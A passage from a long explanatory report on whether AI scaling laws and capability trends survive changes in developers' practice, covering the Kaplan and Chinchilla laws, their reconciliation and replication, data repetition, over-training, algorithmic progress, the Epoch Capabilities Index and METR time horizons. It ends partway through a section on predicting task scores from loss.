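# Whether AI scaling laws and capability trends hold when developers change training and release practice

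## What are scaling laws and capability trends, and what does it take for one to hold?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's error or score to its number of parameters, or to the compute or data used to train it. A capability trend is a fitted relation between the calendar date and the best measured performance of AI models. A developer can use a scaling law to estimate from a few small models how well a far larger one will perform, before paying to train it. Anyone can extend a capability trend from the past few years to estimate the best performance in the next year.

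Either way, the forecaster assumes that the relation continues beyond the data. But a relation fitted to models trained and released in one way may not hold when developers change their practice, as they have several times. Developers first put most of their effort into ever larger training runs on text prediction, then added heavy reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and more recently began to restrict or withhold some of their strongest models.

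### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a formula with adjustable numbers, often many billions, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During pretraining, the developer runs the network on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

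Pretraining loss measures the error that remains in a model's predictions after pretraining. Researchers compute it on text held out of training by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct token. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.7 means that the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 1 in 15, and a loss of 2.2 means a probability of about 1 in 9.

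Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation takes. In pretraining, it grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens of text, so a developer with more compute can train a bigger network, train on more text, or do some of each.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, which doesn't make it a useful assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. Some of it is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, are mostly a product of this kind of RL. OpenAI introduced them with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024.

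Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. A reasoning model can score better on a hard problem if it is allowed to write for longer or try several times, so a test score now depends partly on how much inference compute the tester allows. The training recipe is everything about training other than its scale (the data mix, the optimiser settings, the objectives and the order of the stages).

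### Three links that people run together

A claim that "scaling still works" or that it has "hit a wall" could be about how loss depends on resources, how ability on tasks depends on loss, or how the best ability available changes over time.

The link from resources to loss is the classic scaling law. Researchers usually write it as a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 1.7, α is 0.1, and a starting compute budget gives a loss of 2.7, which is 1.0 above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies that excess by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, and the loss falls to 2.49. Two more tenfold increases lower it to 2.33 and then 2.20, so halving the excess takes about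 a thousand times the compute. Each tenfold increase shrinks the excess by the same proportion, so the excess falls along a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes.

A loss of 2.20 doesn't show whether a model can repair a broken program. The link between loss and ability needs its own evidence and tends to be less regular, because scores on a test that is far too hard or far too easy for a model barely change when the model improves. Post-training and inference compute also affect this link. Two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in what they do if only one has been through RL.

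Some researchers skip the loss and relate compute to ability directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did so for families of models that share a recipe. (Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.) Within a family they expect a straight line:

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k is how much ability increases with compute. The intercept b represents the quality of the recipe, so a higher b means that reaching the same ability takes less compute.

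The equation also helps explain why the best ability rises over time. A capability trend rises because budgets grow and recipes improve, and its slope is the sum of the two effects. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best ability rose by about 0.55 of their units a year, and that better recipes alone would have given about 0.3 of that, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. That leaves roughly 0.25 for compute, which at their average k of 0.168 would require training compute to grow about 4.4-fold every year. If budgets stopped growing and recipes kept improving at the same rate, the trend would slow to little more than half its pace, even though the scaling law still held. A new kind of training that raised b quickly would steepen the trend, also without changing k.

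### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Plotting a trend over time requires a single number for each model's ability. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) is a poor source for that number, because a benchmark that separates one year's models is too easy for the next year's, and many pairs of models have never been tested on the same one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, deals with this by item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, the expected score of a model m on a benchmark b is

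score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the slope α_b (unrelated to the power-law exponent) sets how sharply the score changes around that point. In textbook item response theory each item is one question, but Epoch treats a whole benchmark as one item and uses the model's average score on it.

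Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A sharp rise on one benchmark can therefore come from a modest gain in capability.

In practice only the scores are known, so Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. The 2025 version had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch can still place them all on one scale because many models were scored on more than one benchmark.

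The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 160 is above GPT-5 by half the gap between those two. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only differences and relative slopes are meaningful, not absolute values, and a model's score can shift slightly when new results for other models arrive.

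Epoch does not use release dates or compute to fit the ECI, so if the best ECI rises in a straight line over time, that trend is not built into the method. The claim that ten points are the same step everywhere on the scale is weaker because it assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different curve would space the same models somewhat differently.

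### How the time horizon is built

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software tasks and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, took people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, and one eight-hour task was to speed up a trading backtester by writing custom code for graphics processors. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, or an estimate where no usable times exist.

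For each model METR then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are numbers fitted to that model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve as h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 0.8, the 80% horizon is about 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found gaps of this size, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They then regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release date. A straight line in that regression means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

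The name "time horizon" can mislead. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

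METR's method differs from the ECI mainly in how it estimates difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR bases it on how long tasks take humans and assumes that each doubling of that time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks by allowing the increase to vary. They found that difficulty rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

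This weakens the trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their own estimates of underlying ability, and the plotted points fell almost exactly on METR's series. METR's curve seems to track something real about ability, though measuring that ability in minutes is doubtful.

The longest horizon estimates are also uncertain because few tasks are long enough to test them. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better than the real ones, the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without stray failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

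The two measures agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and around the ECI's launch a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The ECI's straight line and the time horizon's exponential curve therefore show much the same trend, and whether AI progress looks "linear" or "exponential" depends on the measure.

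### What it means for a relation to hold

A scaling law or capability trend can hold in three senses after developers change their practice. Its functional form holds if the new results still follow the same kind of curve, such as a power law or a straight line, even if the coefficients change. Its coefficients hold if the old values still fit. Its forecasts hold if predictions from the old fit match the new results within the forecaster's stated error.

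A relation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In pretraining, the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper kept power laws but fitted different exponents from earlier work, which changed the advice on how to split a compute budget between network size and training text. For trends over time, Epoch AI has fitted separate straight lines to the best reasoning models and the best non-reasoning models. Both lines fit well, so the form held, but the coefficients changed, with the reasoning line more than twice as steep.

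It is less clear how well forecasts held up. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, inside the non-reasoning line's 90% band, which ran from about 127 to 138. In December o1 scored 142.7, well above the band's upper end, which was then near 139. Epoch drew these bands with hindsight, so a forecaster in September 2024 would have had different ones. Ho and colleagues came closer to a real forecast by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, and found that it would have underestimated the following year only slightly. This test means little unless the width of the error band is also stated, because a wide enough band would fit almost any result.

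A trend can also break in more than one way. The table below shows an invented series in which the best score rises by 10 points a year until the trend breaks around year 3.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Level shift: one jump of 8 points in year 3 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 138 | 148 | 158 | 168 |
| Slope change: 15 points a year after year 3 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 145 | 160 | 175 |
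| New test after year 3, old models keep their old scores | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 145 | 160 | 175 |
| New test, every model scored again | 85 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 | 175 |

After a level shift, progress continues at the old rate from a higher starting point, and a forecaster who missed the jump stays wrong by 8 points. After a slope change, the error grows each year and reaches 15 points by year 6. In year 4, though, the level shift still looks larger, at 148 compared with 145 for the slope change, so a forecaster with a year of data could easily mistake one for the other. Real breaks may combine the two. Epoch's line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, when the line for non-reasoning models is near 132.6, and rises faster from there.

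The fourth row is identical to the third, but here the pace of AI progress did not change. The new test spreads models out more, so a real gain of 10 points registers as 15. No statistical analysis of the published series can tell these two cases apart, but scoring the old models on the new test can, because the kink disappears if the new test caused it, as the last row shows. METR did something similar in January 2026 for Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates moved somewhat, although the models were the same.

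### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique", which attacked the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The models' coefficients summarised how households and firms had behaved, and that behaviour depended partly on the policies in force at the time. Under a new policy, people would form new expectations and act differently, so the coefficients would change and the models would fail to predict the policy's effects.

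The standard example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. If the pattern arose because inflation surprised firms and workers, a government that deliberately raises inflation to create jobs will soon lose those jobs, because people will come to expect the inflation. Lucas's followers concluded that economists should look for parameters that don't change when policy does, such as tastes and technology, and build their models from those.

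Lucas's argument applies to AI by analogy, and the analogy fits capability trends best. The slope of such a trend depends on how fast developers raise their budgets, which kinds of training they favour, which models they release and how soon, and which benchmarks people choose to run. The past series doesn't show what the slope would be under different decisions. Ho and colleagues give a similar warning about their own extrapolation, which they call naive because it leaves out "the drivers of the trend". They say that a slowdown in compute or the automation of AI research could change the trend, and they suspect that reasoning models had already done so. Developers also know which benchmarks the public watches and can train towards them, which parallels the role of expectations in Lucas's argument.

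Controlled training experiments fit the analogy less well. In these experiments, a researcher fixes the training recipe, varies the compute, and measures the loss. The network does not respond strategically to forecasts during pretraining. An exponent estimated this way is closer to the stable parameters that economists looked for. Anyone who doubts that it holds under a new recipe can train a few small models and measure it again, whereas nobody can rerun 2019 to 2025 with different release policies.

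But that stability applies only to the recipe the researcher tested. When Ho and colleagues estimated k, the ability gained per unit of log compute, for three generations of Meta's Llama models, they got 0.18, 0.20 and then 0.12. The estimates are rough because each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the third generation was different. Which estimate one uses still matters, because a lower k means crediting more of past progress to better recipes. The estimates from the first two generations imply that the compute needed for a given ability fell four- or fivefold a year, while the estimate from the third implies that it fell twentyfold.

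## Did the laws for pretraining survive changes in training recipes?

In both of the best-known scaling laws for pretraining, loss falls as a power law, but the two laws imply different ways to allocate a compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), mostly from OpenAI, is based on networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, is based on more than 400 models, the largest of about 16 billion parameters.

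Both teams studied how to split a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Pretraining compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so doubling one at fixed compute means halving the other. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both grow as about C^0.50. A developer with a thousand times more compute would therefore use about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens under the first law, and about 32 times as many of each under the second.

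Developers followed the first law for a while. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same amount. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Chinchilla used almost 200 times the compute of the largest runs behind one of the team's three estimates, which made this a demanding out-of-sample test.

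### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers usually lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. That would make training on less text look less effective than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation, attributing the disagreement to Kaplan's use of early losses from unfinished runs.

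Later experiments support a different conclusion. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt Kaplan's set-up and corrected it one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives the results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. The middle column shows the exponent for parameters, and the last shows how the best ratio of tokens to parameters varied across compute budgets.

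| Set-up | Exponent | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, rebuilt | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Instead tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The value in the first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88 and reached 0.73 only after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text processed in each step.

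The last layer of a network turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimates. This hardly matters for a large network, where the layer accounts for about 10% of the compute, but in the smallest networks it accounts for about 90%.

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models had to train for longer than was otherwise worthwhile to complete it, so they appeared to need a lot of text. Beyond that point, the best amount of text grew only slowly with compute, so larger networks looked like the better use of extra compute.

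The remaining gap came mostly from the optimiser settings. With Kaplan's fixed batch of about half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other setting for each model size, and found an exponent of 0.50. They did this with a learning rate held constant within each run and losses measured partway through training, which is hard to reconcile with Hoffmann's explanation.

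*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also excluded the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token to the network. In a network with around 10 million other parameters, embeddings make up half the total. Pearce and Song assumed Chinchilla's law was true, simulated networks of Kaplan's sizes, and fitted a power law without counting the embeddings. They got exponents of 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which version of Chinchilla's coefficients they used. They then trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

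These two accounts overlap, since the last layer and the embeddings are closely related. Porian's is more complete, because Pearce and Song didn't look at the warm-up and they explain Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73 rather than the original 0.88.

All of these errors affect small models most, which is why they changed the exponent. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, showed this effect by altering the parameter counts of Chinchilla's models and refitting the law. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed only a constant. Adding the same number of parameters to every count, or subtracting it, matters far more for a small model than for a large one, and the fitted exponent for parameters then ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. They also found that three plausible ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters, which differ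 by up to 15%, all lead to about 20 tokens per parameter.

The exponent moved between 2020 and 2022 largely because researchers counted differently and tuned their small models better. There is little sign that large networks had started to scale differently. The change resembles a break in a trend caused by a new test, except that developers misdirected a great deal of computing before anyone noticed the problem.

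### The formula and its replication

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss itself:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the floor. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. If compute C is 6ND, loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the excess over the floor then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β were equal, N and D should grow at the same rate.

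Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. This formula gave an exponent for N of about 0.46, while the other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
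| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, so it stopped before it found the best values. A lead Chinchilla author confirmed this. The mistake also explains why the Chinchilla paper gave an implausibly narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range this narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The paper then rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

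The original coefficients imply that a model at Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla itself on 20. The corrected coefficients imply about 20, which agrees with the other two estimates.

The effect on the predicted loss is smaller. The next table works it out for GPT-3's and Chinchilla's sizes, with each term rounded separately.

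| Size and fit | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, original fit | 1.693 | 0.062 | 0.221 | 1.976 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| GPT-3, corrected fit | 1.817 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The GPT-3 rows describe a network of GPT-3's size trained on the same number of tokens as GPT-3, but drawn from DeepMind's data. They aren't comparable with any loss OpenAI measured on its own data.

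Under both fits, GPT-3's weak point is its data term. Under the corrected fit, Chinchilla's loss is 0.035 lower than GPT-3's, which means it typically gives the correct token about 3.5% more probability. Part of this gap comes from Chinchilla using 1.9 times as much compute, and the rest from a better split of compute between parameters and data. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.992 for a model trained with GPT-3's compute but with about 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens, so the better split accounts for about half of the gap.

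The two fits describe nearly the same data, but the gap between their predicted losses grows when they are extrapolated. At Chinchilla's size, the predictions differ by 0.05. At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, using each fit's own best split between parameters and data, they are 1.77 and 1.86, a difference of 0.09. A forecaster who fully trusted the form of the law would still have had the wrong coefficients because of a fault in a fitting program.

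The form of Chinchilla's law is also open to question. Kaplan's formula had no floor, and it combined the size and data terms inside a shared exponent instead of adding them separately. The missing floor is one reason Kaplan's exponent for loss against compute was only about 0.05, compared with 0.178 for the excess loss in the corrected Chinchilla fit. *Skaling* (2026) puts Kaplan's kind of coupling back into Chinchilla's law. On Farseer, a large public set of training runs, the hybrid cut errors by more than half when it predicted larger models or longer training than it had been fitted on. For the most distant predictions, though, it did about as well as the plain Chinchilla formula, and a modified Chinchilla fit did best. There isn't yet a clear case for replacing Chinchilla's form in long-range forecasts.

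### Training small models for longer

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. A company that expects its model to answer billions of questions also has to consider the compute used to answer them, which is lower for a smaller model. According to the corrected formula, a 35-billion-parameter model would match Chinchilla's loss after training on about 3.65 trillion tokens. It would take 30% more compute to train than Chinchilla but about half as much to answer each question.

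Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, built this trade-off into the law and concluded that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. Researchers call this over-training. It doesn't make the model worse at predicting text, though it may make it harder to fine-tune. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the argument to models that make several attempts at each question, since a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute.

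Sardana and colleagues tested the law by training 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving even at the highest ratios of tokens to parameters. But coefficients fitted only to runs at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens would help at the extremes. The formula's terms still held, but its coefficients depended on the range of ratios used to fit them.

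Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* by extrapolating over the amount of over-training. With 104 models on three datasets, they fitted a law that predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter. The experiments used for the prediction took 300 times less compute than that run. The two results are compatible because Gadre and colleagues fitted their law with over-training in mind and applied it well short of Sardana's extremes.

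### Reading the same text again

Chinchilla's law assumes that every token is new. That becomes unrealistic as models grow, because developers run short of good text and must repeat some of it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, some for up to 1,500 epochs (complete passes over the same data).

They kept Chinchilla's formula but replaced the number of tokens with an effective number D′:

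D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The value of repeated data decays exponentially with each pass after the first, with a fitted constant (R*) of about 15 repeats. With 100 billion unique tokens, four passes are worth about 372 billion fresh tokens, 7% less than the 400 billion processed. Sixteen passes process 1.6 trillion tokens but are worth about 1.05 trillion fresh ones, and fifty passes process 5 trillion but are worth 1.54 trillion. However many passes are made, the 100 billion unique tokens can't be worth more than about 1.6 trillion fresh ones.

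The experiments support the first part of that curve. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

Repeating data also changes the best way to split compute between model size and training length. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly discount parameters when a network is too large for the available text, and they find that extra parameters lose value faster than extra passes. A developer short of data should therefore increase passes faster than model size. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and a much larger compute budget. A model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's law recommends, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss.

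An uncorrected Chinchilla forecast would fail when training data is repeated, because it would count the fiftieth pass over a page as equal to the first. The formula still worked with a new definition of data, but it doesn't capture overfitting. At 44 passes, the loss of some models began to rise partway through training, while the adjusted law's curve can only flatten out.

Later researchers have built on the idea of effective tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) converts tokens derived from existing data into an equivalent amount of fresh data, and the results then fall back onto the classical line. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses Muennighoff's law to compare how much autoregressive and diffusion language models gain from repeated data. The form of the law has therefore been useful even for diffusion models, which have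 a different training objective and do not generate text strictly one token after another.

### New data and new architectures

Changes in the data mix are harder to judge, because a loss on one collection of text can't be compared directly with a loss on another. Some evidence suggests that they change only a constant in the scaling law. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, the losses were higher than on text like the training data, by roughly the same amount at every scale. Porian and colleagues found nearly the same exponent for the best split of compute between model size and data on both of their training sets, 0.50 and 0.52.

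Some changes to the mix of training data have the same effect as adding more text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into scarce English text helped as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tasks without code.

The exponent for loss against compute is less stable. Porian and colleagues estimated it at about 0.1, while Hoffmann's original coefficients imply 0.154 and the corrected ones 0.178. The difference greatly affects forecasts, because halving the excess loss takes about 1,000 times the compute at 0.1 but about 50 times at 0.178. The teams used different data, tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and ranges of compute, and nobody has fully separated the effects of each. An exponent from one developer's data is therefore a poor guide to another's.

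Researchers also disagree about whether newer recipes change the best split between parameters and data. Porian and colleagues discuss two results that differ from Chinchilla's. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models, found that more tokens per parameter were best and credited improvements in training since Chinchilla. DeepSeek, also Chinese, reported an exponent for parameters of 0.578 on one dataset and credited the data's quality. Porian and colleagues used the same dataset and a recipe with most of the newer improvements, but their results stayed close to Chinchilla's. They suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of the text. On this evidence, Chinchilla's split has held up fairly well, though Porian's largest model had only 901 million parameters.

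Porian and colleagues also found that extrapolating reliably from small experiments depends on careful tuning. When they tuned every model size properly, a power law with a floor fitted the loss and extrapolated well, and a final run at a larger budget landed on the predicted curve. With worse settings, the same kind of curve extrapolated poorly. A smooth law may therefore be partly a sign of good tuning.

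### Do better algorithms help more at larger scale?

The results so far describe how a single recipe scales. Forecasters also need to know how much is gained by switching to a better recipe. They usually express this gain as a multiplier, meaning how many times less compute the new recipe needs to match the old one. The recipes' scaling exponents determine whether that multiplier stays constant as compute grows.

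Suppose the excess loss at training compute C is A₁C^(−α₁) under the old recipe and A₂C^(−α₂) under the new one. If the exponents are equal, the new recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the new exponent is larger, the saving grows as C^(1 − α₁/α₂). With hypothetical exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the saving grows as C^0.2, so a tenfold saving at 10^16 operations becomes about 160-fold at 10^22 without any further change to the recipe.

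*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in real training runs. It started from a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others, based on a statistical analysis of past models, that better algorithms had made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much each had contributed. Most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM architecture to the Transformer, improved it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 they would have given if their separate gains had multiplied. Even with generous allowances for improvements the team couldn't test, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

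They then trained each kind of network at a range of sizes. A modern Transformer and one without four of the main improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent, so those improvements changed only the constant. The LSTM had a visibly smaller exponent than the Transformer. It needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

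When Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to a typical large budget of 2023, the switch to the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Moving from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's gave another 3.7-fold gain. This second gain also grows with scale, because Kaplan's advice gets worse as budgets increase, though it isn't a change of exponent. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

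This narrows the gap with the 22,000-fold estimate to a factor of 6.5, but a long extrapolation seriously weakens the evidence. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extending a difference between two exponents to budgets many thousands of times larger. Kaplan's law went wrong in the same way, because its exponent depended on how well researchers had set up their small models. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both architectures, and the two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the progress if the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. But they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. Based on this evidence, I think the Transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, but I am much less certain by how much.

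If gains grow with scale, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. A forecaster who extends the 63% figure could therefore project rapid progress without expecting any improvement over current recipes.

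The effects of better recipes also become harder to separate from those of larger budgets. In their main estimate, Ho and colleagues assumed that recipes raise only the intercept b, so that a new recipe adds the same ability at any budget. They note that recipes could instead raise the slope k, making the gain depend on the budget. They would then have overestimated how much progress better recipes would deliver if compute stopped growing, because some of the estimated progress came from using new recipes at ever larger scales.

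*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this to forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute, so enough research could raise capabilities without limit on a fixed stock of chips. In the paper's extreme alternative, a better algorithm helps only while there is enough compute to exploit it, so a sudden leap in research would have to wait for more chips. The paper treats the usual model as conclusively refuted, but experiments on such small networks can't establish that. They do give forecasters a reason to test a new recipe at several scales before assuming its gain is the same at all of them.

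## Does pretraining loss still predict what a finished model can do?

A lower pretraining loss is useful mainly if it makes a model better at tasks that people care about. For base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, loss and task performance have often looked strongly linked. Several teams found that two base models with the same loss tend to get similar task scores, even if one has more parameters and the other was trained on more text. Post-training complicates this link because developers can now use it to raise a model's scores much higher without changing the base model's loss.

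### From loss to task scores

Researchers call a formula that predicts task scores from loss or compute a downstream scaling law. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such laws work. They reused the results of Gadre and colleagues, whose law for over-trained models had predicted loss well, and plotted scores on 46 tasks against loss. In the best case, the points follow a simple curve:

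score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

The constants a, b and c differ by task. If the curve fits, scores plotted against the transformed loss form a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to predict a larger model's score.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) behaved this way. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped after a long flat stretch, or showed no trend or only a very noisy one. These tasks came from well-known, widely used benchmarks.

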